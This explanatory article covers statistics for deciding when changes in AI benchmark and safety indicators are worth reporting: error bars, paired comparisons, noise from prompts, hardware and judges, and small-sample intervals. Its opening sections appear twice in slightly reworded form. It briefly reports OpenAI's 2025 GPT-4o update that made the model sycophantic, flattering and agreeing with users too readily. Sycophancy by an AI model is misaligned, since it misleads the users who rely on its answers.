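# Deciding when a change in an AI capability or safety indicator is worth reporting

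## What is a reporting threshold, and what errors does it trade off?

AI developers, independent evaluators and government institutes track AI systems by repeating the same measurements on successive models, such as how many questions a model answers correctly on a fixed test (a benchmark) or how often it complies with harmful requests. Each quantity tracked this way is an indicator. Indicators change from model to model, partly by chance, so someone has to decide which changes are worth reporting publicly. A reporting threshold is a rule, fixed in advance, for making that decision.

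In US policy, "reporting threshold" can also refer to the size of a training run. President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI set up reporting for developers who trained models with more than 10^26 floating-point operations (basic arithmetic steps), but it was reversed in January 2025, according to *Safety Features for a Centralised AGI Project* (2025). The threshold discussed here applies to changes in an indicator's measured results.

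Suppose that a model answers 350 of 500 benchmark questions correctly (70%), and its successor answers 365 correctly on the same test (73%). An evaluator might hesitate to report this as progress, because the first model would probably have gotten a different score on another 500 questions of the same kind, and because a 3-point gain may be too small to matter.

An evaluator has to set the threshold before seeing the result, because someone who has already seen a score of 73% can always pick a cut-off that 73% clears. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (2026) gives a numerical example for a company whose AI may be speeding up the company's own progress. The company has crossed the threshold if its models improve at least five times as fast as a baseline rate, measured over a gap of at least three months between successive models. A company that releases models more often than every three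 months could never trigger this rule, however fast its models improved, so the proposal also allows a comparison with an older model.

### The basic vocabulary, on 500 questions

The indicator in the example is the share of correct answers, which stands in for a capability. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) points out that a capability can't be measured directly, unlike a person's height.

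The 70% is an estimate of the score that unlimited measurement would give, but "unlimited measurement" can be defined in more than one way. Anthropic's *A statistical approach to model evaluations* (2024) treats the questions as a sample from an unseen "question universe" and aims to estimate the average score across that universe. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) calls this average generalized accuracy and distinguishes it from benchmark accuracy, which is performance on the fixed set of questions. According to NIST's *New Report*, two models may differ significantly in benchmark accuracy but not in generalized accuracy, because estimates of generalized accuracy carry extra uncertainty from which questions were included in the test. Most people who quote a benchmark score want to say something about the wider universe, and the calculations that follow assume this.

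The standard error is the typical distance between the estimate and the true value. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) gives it as √(p(1 − p)/n) for a share p of correct answers on n independent questions. For the first model that is √(0.70 × 0.30/500), or 2.05 percentage points, and for the successor it is 1.99 points. Each score is therefore uncertain by about 2 points, compared with a gain of 3 points between the two models.

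A 95% confidence interval extends 1.96 standard errors to each side of the estimate, which gives 66.0% to 74.0% for the old model and 69.1% to 76.9% for the new one. Over many uses, 95% of the intervals calculated this way contain the true value if the method's assumptions hold. The standard error of the gain is the square root of the sum of the two squared standard errors, about 2.9 points, so the interval for the gain runs from −2.6 to +8.6 points. This interval is provisional because it treats the two scores as if the models had answered different questions. A paired comparison, question by question, usually gives a narrower interval.

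The p-value for the gain is 0.29. If the two models had the same true value, and every other assumption behind the calculation were correct, a gap of 3 points or more in either direction would occur about 29% of the time. This is not a 29% probability that the models are equally good, since the calculation assumes that they are. *Statistical tests, P values, confidence intervals, and power* (Greenland, Senn and colleagues, 2016) lists 25 such misreadings, and training does not seem to eliminate them. Lytsy, Johansson and colleagues (2026) reviewed 55 studies with more than 15,000 participants in *Inferences of p-values, statistically significant results, and confidence intervals* and found persistent errors in every group, including instructors of methodology.

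Two 95% intervals can overlap even when the difference between their estimates has a p-value below 0.05, so the popular shortcut of checking for overlap is unreliable. Greenland and colleagues construct an example where the p-value is 0.03. For separate samples, if one interval contains the other estimate, the p-value must be above 0.05. That is the case here, because the old model's interval contains the other estimate, 73%.

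Power is the chance, worked out before a test is run, that the test will detect a true change of a given size. If the successor really were 3 points better, the rough calculation above would show a significant gain at the 5% level only about 18% of the time. A test of 500 questions is small for detecting a difference of that size. In Miller's example, detecting a 3-point difference 80% of the time takes about 969 questions, even with a paired comparison and no randomness in the models' answers, both of which reduce the number needed.

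### Three questions that are easy to confuse

If the 500 questions are mathematics problems and the evaluator writes that the new model is better at mathematics, readers will infer three things, any of which can be false when the other two are true: that the score changed by more than noise, that the change is large enough to matter, and that the score measures mathematical ability.

Noise is the best understood of the three, but evaluators often don't check for it. In *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025), 29 experts reviewed 445 articles that introduced language-model benchmarks at leading conferences. Only 16.0% of the articles used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results. The review covers work up to 2024 and leaves out benchmarks that companies released without peer review, so current practice may be better or worse. *Why AI Evaluations Need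 Error Bars* describes adoption of the available statistical tools as uneven. According to ExecutiveGov, a NIST draft recommends that evaluators give confidence intervals or standard errors and qualify their claims.

With enough questions, almost any difference can be distinguished from noise, so the size of a change has to be judged separately. If each model answers 50,000 questions, a rise from 70.0% to 70.6% has a p-value of about 0.04, but users probably wouldn't notice it. In *When LLMs get significantly worse*, Kübler, Budhathoki and colleagues (2026) developed a test for whether a model has lost quality after engineers modify it to run more efficiently. The test can attribute a 0.3% drop in accuracy to real degradation. They criticise earlier researchers for calling differences of 0 to 2% negligible, because that range was arbitrary and ignored estimation error. The criticism seems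 right to me, though incomplete.

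## What is a reporting threshold, and what errors does it trade off?

A reporting threshold is a rule, fixed in advance, for deciding which changes in an indicator deserve a public statement. An indicator is any quantity that AI developers, independent evaluators or government institutes measure repeatedly, on one model after another, such as how many questions a model answers correctly on a fixed test (a benchmark) or how often it complies with harmful requests. Some of the change from one model to the next is due to chance, so not every change is worth reporting.

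"Reporting threshold" has another meaning in US policy. According to *Safety Features for a Centralised AGI Project* (2025), President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI required reporting from developers who trained models with more than 10^26 floating-point operations (elementary steps of arithmetic), until the order was reversed in January 2025. A threshold for indicators applies to changes in measured results rather than to the size of a training run.

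Suppose a model answers 350 of 500 benchmark questions correctly (70%), and its successor answers 365 of the same questions correctly (73%). It is unclear whether the evaluator should report this as progress, because the first model would probably not have scored exactly 70% on another 500 questions of the same kind, and a 3-point gain may be too small to matter.

Evaluators have to set the threshold before they see the result, because someone who has already seen a score of 73% can always pick a cut-off that 73% clears. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (2026) gives a numerical rule for a company whose AI may be speeding up the company's own progress. The company has crossed the threshold if its models improve at least five times as fast as a baseline rate, measured between successive models at least three months apart. A company that releases models more often than every three months could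 never trigger this rule, however fast its models improved, so the paper also allows a comparison with an older model.

### The basic vocabulary, on 500 questions

The indicator in the example is the share of correct answers. It stands in for a capability, which nobody can measure directly the way they would measure a person's height (*Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, 2026).

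The 70% is an estimate of a true value, the score that unlimited measurement would give, which can be defined in more than one way. Anthropic's *A statistical approach to model evaluations* (2024) treats the questions as drawn from an unseen "question universe" and the average score across that universe as the quantity of interest. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) calls this generalized accuracy and distinguishes it from benchmark accuracy, which is performance on only the fixed set of questions. According to NIST's *New Report*, two models may differ significantly in benchmark accuracy but not in generalized accuracy, because generalized accuracy carries extra uncertainty from which questions were included in the test. People who quote a benchmark score usually want to make a claim about the wider universe of questions, and the calculations that follow assume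 this.

The standard error is the typical distance between the estimate and the true value. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) gives it as √(p(1 − p)/n) for a share p of correct answers on n independent questions. For the first model that is √(0.70 × 0.30/500), or 2.05 percentage points, and for the successor it is 1.99 points. Each standard error is about two-thirds the size of the 3-point gain between the models.

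A 95% confidence interval extends 1.96 standard errors to each side of the estimate, which gives 66.0% to 74.0% for the old model and 69.1% to 76.9% for the new one. If the assumptions hold, 95% of the intervals produced this way over many uses contain the true value. The standard error of the gain is the square root of the sum of the two squared standard errors, about 2.9 points, so the interval for the gain runs from −2.6 to +8.6 points. This interval is provisional because it treats the two scores as if the models had faced different questions. A paired comparison, question by question, usually gives a narrower interval.

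The p-value for the gain is 0.29. If the two models had the same true value, and every other assumption behind the calculation were correct, a gap of 3 points or more in either direction would occur about 29% of the time. This does not mean there is a 29% probability that the models are equally good, because the calculation assumes they are. *Statistical tests, P values, confidence intervals, and power* (Greenland, Senn and colleagues, 2016) lists 25 such misreadings, and training does not seem to prevent them. *Inferences of p-values, statistically significant results, and confidence intervals* (Lytsy, Johansson and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 55 studies with more than 15,000 participants and found misunderstandings in all groups, including statisticians and methodology instructors.

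Two 95% intervals can overlap even when the p-value for the difference is below 0.05, so the popular shortcut of checking for overlap is unreliable. Greenland and colleagues construct an example in which the p-value is 0.03. For separate samples, if one interval contains the other estimate, the p-value must be above 0.05. That is the case here, because the old model's interval contains the new model's estimate of 73%.

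A test's power is the chance, calculated beforehand, that it will detect a true change of a given size. If the successor really were 3 points better, the gain would be significant at the 5% level only about 18% of the time, using the rough calculation above. A 500-question test is small for detecting a 3-point difference. Miller works through an example in which doing so 80% of the time takes about 969 questions, even with a paired comparison and no randomness in the models' answers.

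### Three questions that are easy to confuse

Suppose the 500 questions are mathematics problems and the evaluator writes that the new model is better at mathematics. Readers will take this to mean that the score rose by more than noise, that the increase is large enough to matter, and that the score measures mathematical ability. Each of these claims needs its own evidence.

Benchmark builders often don't estimate the noise in their results, though statisticians have had formulas for it for a century. For *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025), 29 experts reviewed 445 articles that introduced language-model benchmarks at leading conferences. Only 16.0% of the articles used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results. The review covers work up to 2024 and leaves out benchmarks that companies released without peer review, so current practice may be better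 or worse. *Why AI Evaluations Need Error Bars* describes adoption of the available statistical tools as uneven. A NIST draft recommends that evaluators report confidence intervals or standard errors and qualify their claims, according to ExecutiveGov.

A statistically significant difference can still be too small to matter, because with enough questions almost any difference can be distinguished from noise. If each model answers 50,000 questions, a rise in accuracy from 70.0% to 70.6% has a p-value of about 0.04, but users would be unlikely to notice it. *When LLMs get significantly worse* (Kübler, Budhathoki and colleagues, 2026) presents a test for whether a model has lost quality after engineers modify it to make it cheaper to run. The test can attribute a drop in accuracy of as little as 0.3% to real degradation. The paper criticises earlier researchers for calling differences of 0 to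 2% negligible, since that range was arbitrary and ignored estimation error. The criticism is fair, but whether a real drop of 0.3% matters still depends on what people use the model for.

Construct validity is whether a number measures what its name implies, and collecting more data does not improve it. Bean and colleagues give the example of AIME, a mathematics exam that keeps the arithmetic easy because students sit it without a calculator. A model's score would therefore not predict how it handles larger numbers, which language models struggle with. Leaked questions also weaken validity. If the successor had seen 15 of the 500 problems during training, its 73% could be repeatable and still show no gain in ability. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026) makes the general point that a benchmark can reproduce the same score while systematically failing to cover what it is meant to measure. Only 53.4% of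 the articles in Bean and colleagues' review offered any evidence of construct validity.

### False alarms and missed changes

An evaluator can raise a false alarm, by reporting a change when none that matters has occurred, or miss a change, by not reporting one that matters. Textbooks on statistical testing call the corresponding mistakes type I and type II errors. The significance level, usually 5%, is the long-run rate of false alarms that the tester accepts when nothing has changed.

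For a fixed number of questions, changing the cut-off to reduce one kind of error increases the other. Suppose that the evaluator reports progress whenever the score rises by at least some minimum amount, and that a true gain of 5 points would matter. With 500 questions per model and the standard error of 2.9 points, the chances are as follows.

| Report progress if the score rises by at least | Chance of a false alarm if nothing has changed | Chance of missing a true gain of 5 points |
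|---|---|---|
| 1 point | 36% | 8% |
| 3 points | 15% | 24% |
| 5 points | 4% | 50% |
| 7 points | 1% | 76% |

Only better measurement can lower both error rates. With 2,000 questions, the standard error halves, and the 3-point cut-off then gives a false alarm 2% of the time and misses the 5-point gain 8% of the time.

Which row to choose depends on how much harm each kind of error would do, and the customary 5% isn't based on that. Kübler and colleagues use it but concede that it has no deeper meaning. In *The ASA's Statement on p-Values*, Wasserstein and Lazar repeat a statistician's complaint that colleges teach 0.05 because journals use it, and people use it because they learned it in college.

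False alarms and missed changes harm different people. Take an indicator of danger, such as the share of harmful requests that a model fulfils. If an evaluator wrongly reports a rise, the developer's staff spend time looking for a fault that does not exist, perhaps delaying a release. Officials who read the warning may also pay less attention to the next one, which is plausible but hard to quantify. If the evaluator misses a real rise, the harm falls on users and third parties, who had no part in setting the threshold. For an ordinary capability such as mathematics, missing a 3-point gain harms hardly anyone, while a false claim of progress misleads buyers and other researchers. A single threshold is therefore unlikely to be right for every indicator.

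On April 25, 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT‑4o, then its flagship model, that made it noticeably more sycophantic, meaning too ready to flatter and agree. The company withdrew the update three days later (FXStreet, *OpenAI ignored experts when it released overly agreeable ChatGPT*, 2025). About 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week (OpenAI, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*). OpenAI later wrote that its offline evaluations had generally looked good and that trial users seemed to like the model. Some expert testers had felt that its behaviour was slightly off. A more sensitive reporting threshold would not have helped, because OpenAI had no deployment evaluation that tracked sycophancy and could be given a threshold.

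Between August and early September 2025, three infrastructure bugs intermittently degraded the answers of Anthropic's Claude models. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025) explains that the first complaints were hard to tell from normal variation in user feedback. The company's evaluations did not capture the problem either. The company said this was partly because Claude often recovers well from isolated mistakes (quoted in Willison, *Anthropic*).

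In spring 2026 users complained again, this time about Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool. The company's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* traced the complaints to three separate product changes. Each change affected a different part of the traffic on a different schedule, so users described very different symptoms over six weeks, according to InfoQ's *Anthropic Traces Six Weeks of Claude Code Quality Complaints* (2026). An average over all users would have diluted the effect of each change.

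*Evaluating Human-AI Safety* (2026) argues that, in studies of whether AI helps people cause serious harm, missing a model that pushes a malicious person past a catastrophic threshold is worse than a false alarm. It calls for at least 95% power to detect the smallest effect of safety concern, at a 5% significance level. Researchers more commonly plan for 80% power, which gives a 20% chance of a miss and a 5% chance of a false alarm. At 95% power, both error rates are 5%, which equalizes the two errors but doesn't invert the usual priorities, as the paper claims to do. If a miss is worse, that would justify tolerating a higher rate of false alarms than of misses.

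*Safety Features for a Centralised AGI Project* proposes that a government-led project set its threshold for reporting a capability below the point at which the risk becomes unacceptable. A threshold that low is easier to defend for a report than for a shutdown, since a mistaken report mostly just requires someone to take a second look.

### Why silence needs two meanings of its own

If an evaluator either announces a change or publishes nothing, readers have to guess why nothing was published. The evaluator may have measured precisely and found the two models practically the same, or measured so roughly that a large change could go undetected. Greenland and colleagues warn that a large p-value often indicates only that the data cannot distinguish among many competing hypotheses. In the running example, the p-value of 0.29 does not justify reporting "no change". The interval from −2.6 to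 +8.6 points is as compatible with a gain of 6 points as with no gain.

An evaluator needs at least three verdicts: changed, practically unchanged, and undecided. Assume for illustration that 2 points is the smallest change that matters. An interval from +2.5 to +6.5 points supports "changed", because every value in it is large enough to matter. An interval from −0.8 to +1.4 supports "practically unchanged", because every value in it is too small to matter. An interval that crosses the 2-point line is undecided, such as one from +0.5 to +5, where the gain is probably real but may be trivial. Formal rules refine these boundaries, but "practically unchanged" always requires its own evidence. *Evaluating Human-AI Safety* therefore asks researchers to support any claim of safety with an equivalence test, which checks whether the effect lies within bounds set beforehand, and to stop presenting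 "no significant difference" as reassurance.

The undecided verdict also prevents some false disputes. Greenland and colleagues calculate that when two evaluators independently test for the same real change, each with 80% power, both will find it at most 64% of the time, and only one will find it 32% of the time. If the evaluator who missed it then says nothing, or says "no change", the public sees a contradiction between two tests that may agree quite well.

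The provisional interval doesn't settle whether the rise from 70% to 73% is worth reporting. A paired comparison of the same 1,000 answers could settle it, and so could changing the smallest gain considered worth reporting.

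## How much can a score move when the model has not changed?

Language models choose their words partly at random, so a model that answers the same 500 questions twice will usually get two different scores. Its score will also move if the evaluator swaps in 500 other questions of the same kind, since the model will find some of the new ones easier and some harder. Movement between runs is prediction noise, and movement between sets of questions is data noise. Miller applied this split to language models in 2024. Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, gave the two parts their names and measured them on many benchmarks. The two parts add up:

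total variance = data variance + prediction variance

Variance is the square of the standard deviation. Dividing the total variance by the number of questions and taking the square root gives the standard error of the score. If the model answers question i correctly with probability pᵢ, the data variance is the variance of pᵢ across the questions, and the prediction variance is the average of pᵢ(1 − pᵢ). The value of pᵢ(1 − pᵢ) is zero for a question the model always gets right or always gets wrong, and largest for one it gets right half the time. When answers are either right or wrong, the two variances add up to p(1 − p), where p is the average score. The old model's standard error of 2.05 points in the running example therefore already includes both kinds of noise, although one answer per question is not enough to separate them.

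Miller works through a case where the pᵢ are spread evenly between 0 and 1. The data variance is then 1/12 and the prediction variance 1/6, so prediction noise makes up two-thirds of the total. Averaging K answers to each question divides the prediction variance by K. Two answers per question cut the total variance by a third and four cut it by half, but no number of answers can cut it by more than two-thirds. Only more questions reduce the rest. Ten answers to each of 500 questions don't amount to 5,000 independent questions, so putting n = 5,000 into the formula gives a standard error that is too small.

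### Accuracy on a fixed benchmark and on the wider set of questions

Prediction noise affects both what NIST calls benchmark accuracy and generalized accuracy. Data noise affects only generalized accuracy, because benchmark accuracy concerns a fixed set of questions. *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues, 2026) applied this distinction to 22 frontier models on three benchmarks. On GPQA-Diamond, a set of science questions, the usual standard error gave valid intervals for generalized accuracy but needlessly wide ones for benchmark accuracy. The paper also recommends generalized linear mixed models, which estimate each model's ability and each question's difficulty together. These give narrower intervals but require more assumptions about the data.

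NIST's summary of the work gives an example of two tasks with similar average scores but different amounts of each kind of noise. The tested models averaged roughly 83% both on "Penguins in a Table", a set of word problems about small tables, and on "Formal Fallacies", where the model judges whether an argument is valid. On the penguin problems, the models were more consistent on any one question but varied more from question to question than on Formal Fallacies. An evaluator with money to spend would do better to add more questions to the first task and collect more answers per question on the second.

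Wang criticises the 2026 paper on Terminal-Bench, a benchmark of command-line tasks for AI agents, for basing its confidence intervals on prediction noise alone. Such intervals are fine for benchmark accuracy, but Wang considers that the right target only in cases such as a driving test with published questions or a list of important unsolved problems.

### Repeated runs

Agents, which work through a task in many steps using tools, are especially prone to prediction noise because a small early difference can lead to a different strategy. Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus measured this in *On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (2026) using SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of 500 real software issues where automated tests check the agent's fix. They tested every combination of three open-weight models, two harnesses and two temperature settings, running each of the twelve combinations ten times. The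 best and worst of the ten runs differed by 2.2 to 6.0 percentage points, depending on the combination.

The gap between the highest and lowest scores tends to widen with more runs, so the standard deviation is a better guide. Qwen3-32B, run in the R2E-Gym harness, averaged 23.9% with a standard deviation of 1.4 points. Two single runs of this unchanged agent would differ by 3 points or more about 13% of the time. The total standard error for a score of 23.9% on 500 tasks is 1.9 points, so prediction noise, the variation between runs on the same tasks, supplied roughly half of the total variance.

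Temperature controls how much randomness goes into the choice of each word. A model's output still varies between runs at temperature 0, even though it should always pick the most probable next word. The same agent's score had a standard deviation of 1.8 points at that setting. Lowering the temperature can also change the score itself. Another model, DeepSWE-preview, solved 31.4% of the tasks at temperature 1 and 20.4% at temperature 0.

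Miller advised against lowering the temperature to reduce noise, using a theoretical example of true-or-false questions on which the model's chance of being right is spread evenly between 0 and 1. At temperature 0, each chance is rounded to 0 or 1, so the prediction noise disappears, but the data variance triples from 1/12 to 1/4. Wang found a similar trade-off on CRUXEval, a test of reasoning about computer code. Prediction noise dominated at temperature 0.8 and data noise at 0.2, while the total noise stayed about the same.

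A few unstable tasks can account for most of the movement. *AgentLens* (2026) reports five runs of one coding agent on 32 scenarios, with an average score of 67.28 on a 100-point index and a standard deviation of 0.94. The agent passed the formal checks every time on 15 scenarios, failed every time on one, and had mixed results on the other 16. Five runs are too few to estimate the standard deviation precisely. If the scores follow a normal distribution, the true value could be anywhere from about 0.6 to 2.7 points.

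Evaluators can get a much better estimate of the variance between runs from the same runs if they calculate each question's variance across runs and average the results, instead of comparing the final scores. In Wang's simulated example with 100 questions and five runs, the estimate from final scores had about 500 times the variance of the question-by-question estimate.

### Related questions that fail together

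The usual standard error assumes that the questions are independent. Many benchmarks violate this by asking several questions about one passage of text, or by translating one question into several languages. A model that misunderstands the passage may get all of its questions wrong. Miller's clustered standard error corrects for this:

SE(clustered) = √( SE² + (1/n²) Σ (sᵢ − s̄)(sⱼ − s̄) )

Here SE is the usual standard error, sᵢ is the score on question i, s̄ is the average score, and the sum runs over all ordered pairs of different questions in the same group. When a model tends to get related questions right or wrong together, the products are mostly positive and the standard error grows. The products roughly cancel if the questions in a group are unrelated.

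Correcting for clustering can make the standard error much larger. Using Anthropic's models, Miller found that the clustered standard error was 3.05 times the usual one on DROP, a reading test with 9,622 questions about 588 passages. At that ratio, DROP gives about as much precision as 1,000 independent questions would. The ratio was 1.88 on MGSM, which translates 250 mathematics problems into several languages, and 1.10 on RACE-H, another reading test.

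Qiu (2026), in *How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems*, varied how questions were grouped while keeping their number fixed. The questions came from GSM-Symbolic, a benchmark that uses templates to generate many variants of each school mathematics problem. One small model's score on 100 problems had a standard deviation of 2.7 points when each problem came from a different template, and 9.2 points when the problems were ten variants from each of ten templates. In the second case, the ordinary 95% intervals contained the true score only 51% of the time.

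When questions come in groups, a formula from survey sampling predicts that the standard error is multiplied by roughly √(1 + (m − 1)ρ), where m is the number of questions per group and ρ is the correlation between scores in the same group. Qiu estimated ρ at 0.74 for GSM-Symbolic, which gives a factor of 2.8 for groups of ten. The measured factor was 3.5, mainly because the formula doesn't account for the limited pool of templates the evaluator draws from. A version that does predicted 3.49.

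The effect is smaller on SWE-bench Verified, whose tasks come from 12 software projects. Scores on forty randomly chosen tasks had a standard deviation of 7.1 points, compared with 9.0 for forty tasks from two projects.

Clustered methods need enough groups. When Qiu estimated the uncertainty by resampling whole projects, the supposed 95% intervals contained the true score 53% of the time with two projects and never with one. An evaluator with too few groups has to estimate ρ from other data. Earlier results are often good enough. Ten public submissions to SWE-bench predicted the typical increase for 119 others to within 3%, as long as the tasks came from at least two projects.

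### Prompts, hardware, limits and judges

Repeating a test reveals only the noise from things that vary between runs. If the evaluator uses the same prompt, memory limit and judge every time, any distortion they cause will be the same in every run, and averaging the scores will not remove it.

Prompt wording is the easiest of these to vary. Wang counts prompt formatting and the method for extracting the final answer from a model's reply as sources of prediction noise that an evaluator can measure by changing them and rerunning the test. Wang cites Messing (2026), *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking*, among recent works that split the noise further and study sources such as the prompt and the judge. An evaluator can treat several equally reasonable prompts as a sample, just like the questions. Trying several prompts matters most when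 comparing models, because a wording that suits the old model may not suit its successor.

Hardware adds noise because computers round numbers, and the rounding error in a sum depends on the order of addition. That order varies with the type of chip, the number of chips and how many requests are processed together. A small rounding difference can change which of two almost equally probable words the model chooses, and the rest of the answer may then diverge. *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025) compared 12 such hardware settings while the model always chose its most probable word. Accuracy varied between settings, but less so when numbers were stored at higher precision. For coding agents, the standard deviations of 1.0 to 1.8 points that Bjarnason and colleagues describe at temperature 0 show roughly how large this noise can be, although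 they also include variation from the software environment.

The resource limits in a harness can move a score by more than the gap between competing models. In Anthropic's *Quantifying infrastructure noise in agentic coding evals* (2026), engineers ran one Claude model on Terminal-Bench 2.0 under six settings for memory and processing power. The strictest setting stopped a task as soon as it exceeded the benchmark's recommended resources. The score was 6 points higher with no limits than under the strictest setting.

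Raising the resource limits to three times the recommended level cut crashes from 5.8% of tasks to 2.1%, but the score stayed within noise because most of the crashed tasks would have failed anyway. Beyond that level, the score rose by almost 4 points, while crashes fell by only another 1.6 points. The looser limits had made the test easier by letting the agent succeed with approaches that need a lot of memory, such as installing large software packages. On SWE-bench, where tasks need less memory, five times the memory raised the score by only 1.54 points.

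Anthropic concludes that readers should be sceptical of leaderboard differences below 3 points until they know that the settings match. It adds that pass rates seem to vary with the time of day, probably because of network traffic, but it hasn't measured this formally. The maintainers of Terminal-Bench have since used Anthropic's method to set the limits for version 4.0, which produces fewer timeouts and errors than version 3.0.

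Many tasks have no automatic check, so another language model grades the answers. This judge can grade the same answer differently on different occasions. In *AgentLens*, whether the agent's work passed formal checks accounted for 60.5% of the variance between runs, so the parts of the index that a judge scores accounted for at most 39.5%. That remainder alone would produce a standard deviation of about 0.6 points, and some of it reflects real differences in the agent's work. This figure does not measure consistent bias, such as a judge always favouring long answers. Such a bias would add no noise between runs but could still raise the score of a successor model that writes longer answers.

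### Comparing two models question by question

So far, we have treated the running example's scores of 70% and 73% as if they came from separate sets of questions, which gave the difference a standard error of about 2.9 points. The 3-point gain is 1.05 standard errors. This ratio, called the z-score, must reach 1.96 for the gain to be significant at the 5% level.

Both models answered the same questions, however, and a question that is hard for one is usually hard for the other. A paired comparison takes this into account by subtracting the two scores on each question before calculating the variance:

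Var(A − B) = Var(A) + Var(B) − 2 Cov(A, B)

The covariance, Cov(A, B), is positive when the models tend to get the same questions right. For answers that are either right or wrong, Wang gives an equivalent formula that needs only two counts. If g is the share of questions that only the new model gets right and l is the share that only the old model gets right, the variance is g + l − (g − l)².

Suppose the new model gained 30 questions and lost 15. Then g is 0.06 and l is 0.03, so the variance is 0.0891 and the standard error is √(0.0891/500), or about 1.3 points. The z-score is now 2.2 and the p-value is about 0.025. The 95% interval for the gain runs from +0.4 to +5.6 points, compared with −2.6 to +8.6 before. An exact test, which treats the 45 changed questions as coin flips, gives a p-value of 0.036.

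The result depends heavily on how many questions changed hands. All of the following cases have the same scores of 70% and 73%.

| Questions gained | Questions lost | Standard error of the gain | z-score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15 | 0 | 0.8 points | 3.9 |
| 30 | 15 | 1.3 points | 2.2 |
| 60 | 45 | 2.0 points | 1.5 |
| 110 | 95 | 2.9 points | 1.05 |

The last row shows what an evaluator would expect if the two models' successes were unrelated, and it matches the unpaired calculation. Readers who see only the two averages can't tell which row applies. This is a good reason for evaluators to publish results for each question.

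To find out which cases are typical, Wang compared every pair of models on each benchmark, more than 100,000 pairs in all, and found that the noise in a paired comparison is quite predictable. For models of similar ability, the variance of the difference is usually close to p(1 − p), the variance of a single model's score. In the running example, that gives a standard error of about 2 points, as in the third row of the table. The 30 and 15 split therefore describes two models that agree more than most pairs do, as an original and a slightly modified version might. For a typical pair, the rise from 70% to 73% would still not be significant.

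Wang also found that prediction noise usually exceeds data noise in paired comparisons. Pairing removes much of the data noise, since both models answer the same easy and hard questions, but it can't remove prediction noise, because each model's random choices are independent of the other's. On MATH500, a set of 500 mathematics problems, the standard error from data noise was typically less than half that from prediction noise. Averaging several answers per question therefore makes a paired comparison much less noisy.

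Wang illustrates the combined effect on HumanEval, a benchmark of 164 programming problems, for models that solve about half of them.

| Method | Standard error of the difference | Difference needed for p < 0.05 |
|---|---|---|
| Unpaired | 6 points | 11 points |
| Unpaired, with averaging | 4 points | 8 points |
| Paired | 4 points | 8 points |
| Paired, with averaging | 1–2 points | 2–4 points |

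The finding has limits. On CRUXEval at low temperature, data noise was the larger part. Wang's data all come from tests of correctness, so indicators such as the rate of harmful answers may behave differently. Wang also does not correct for related questions. Averaging can also make very small differences statistically significant. Wang imagines one model that answers every true-or-false question correctly 60% of the time and another that does so 61% of the time. With enough answers per question, the second is clearly better, but both would score 100% if only each model's most common answer to each question were scored.

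### The smallest change a test can detect

A test can't reliably detect a true change that is only just large enough to reach significance. If the true gain on HumanEval were exactly 11 points, an unpaired test would produce a result above the 11-point cut-off only about half the time. The minimum detectable change is the true change that a test would detect with a stated probability, called its power and usually set at 80%. At the 5% significance level and 80% power, it equals 2.8 standard errors (1.96 for the significance level plus 0.84 for the power). On HumanEval this is about 15 points for the unpaired test and 3 to 6 points with pairing and averaging.

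For the running example, the minimum detectable change is 8 points unpaired, 5.7 points for a typical pair, and 3.7 points for two models that agree as closely as those in the 30 and 15 split. Even with that much agreement, a 500-question test would detect a true gain of 3 points only about 61% of the time.

To plan the size of a test, Miller turns the calculation around. The number of questions needed to detect a change δ is

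n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (ω² + σ²_A/K + σ²_B/K) / δ²

where ω² is the data variance of the paired difference, σ²_A and σ²_B are the prediction variances of the two models, and K is the number of answers per question. Miller's example sets ω² at 1/9, the prediction variances at zero and δ at 3 points, which gives the figure of 969 questions. Miller says that this value of ω² follows from a correlation of 0.5 between the models' scores, but the formula for paired variance gives 1/12 in that case, and 727 questions. A value of 1/9 corresponds to a correlation of one-third.

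Leaving out prediction noise makes a larger difference than that slip. If each model has a prediction variance of 1/6, as it does when difficulty is evenly spread, the same test needs about 3,900 questions with one answer each, or about 1,260 with ten answers each. Many benchmarks have a fixed number of questions, so the evaluator can change only K, the number of answers per question. Miller calculates that on a benchmark of 198 questions, raising K from one to ten lowers the minimum detectable change from about 13 points to about 7.5.

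These calculations need variance estimates, which evaluators can take from earlier models. The estimates may be out of date if a new generation of models is more or less consistent than the last.

### Benchmarks too small for the usual formulas

All the intervals above rely on the central limit theorem, under which the average of many independent values follows a normal distribution, or bell curve. *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova, 2025) argues that many benchmarks are too small to rely on the theorem. For example, MLE-Bench has 75 machine-learning competitions, and one edition of the AIME mathematics exam has 15 problems.

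The failure is most obvious at the extremes. If a model solves all 15 AIME problems, the formula √(p(1 − p)/n) gives a standard error of zero, so the 95% interval runs from 100% to 100%, a certainty that 15 problems can't justify. Bowyer and colleagues recommend the Wilson interval, which includes every true score that a 5% significance test would not reject given the observed result. Here it runs from 80% to 100%. A Bayesian interval that starts by treating all true scores as equally likely is almost the same, from 79% to 99.8%.

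The researchers simulated tens of thousands of evaluations with known true scores and counted how often each method's intervals contained the true score. With 100 questions, the normal formula's 95% intervals did so 92.5% of the time, a modest shortfall, but they did considerably worse with fewer questions. The clustered and paired versions of the formula also fell short on small benchmarks. For clustered questions, only a Bayesian method that modelled the groups produced intervals that contained the true score as often as they should at every benchmark size.

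The simulations somewhat favoured the Bayesian methods, since the true scores came from the same distribution that those methods assumed. As a check, further simulations used models that were mostly strong or mostly weak, and the Bayesian intervals generally still did no worse than the normal ones.

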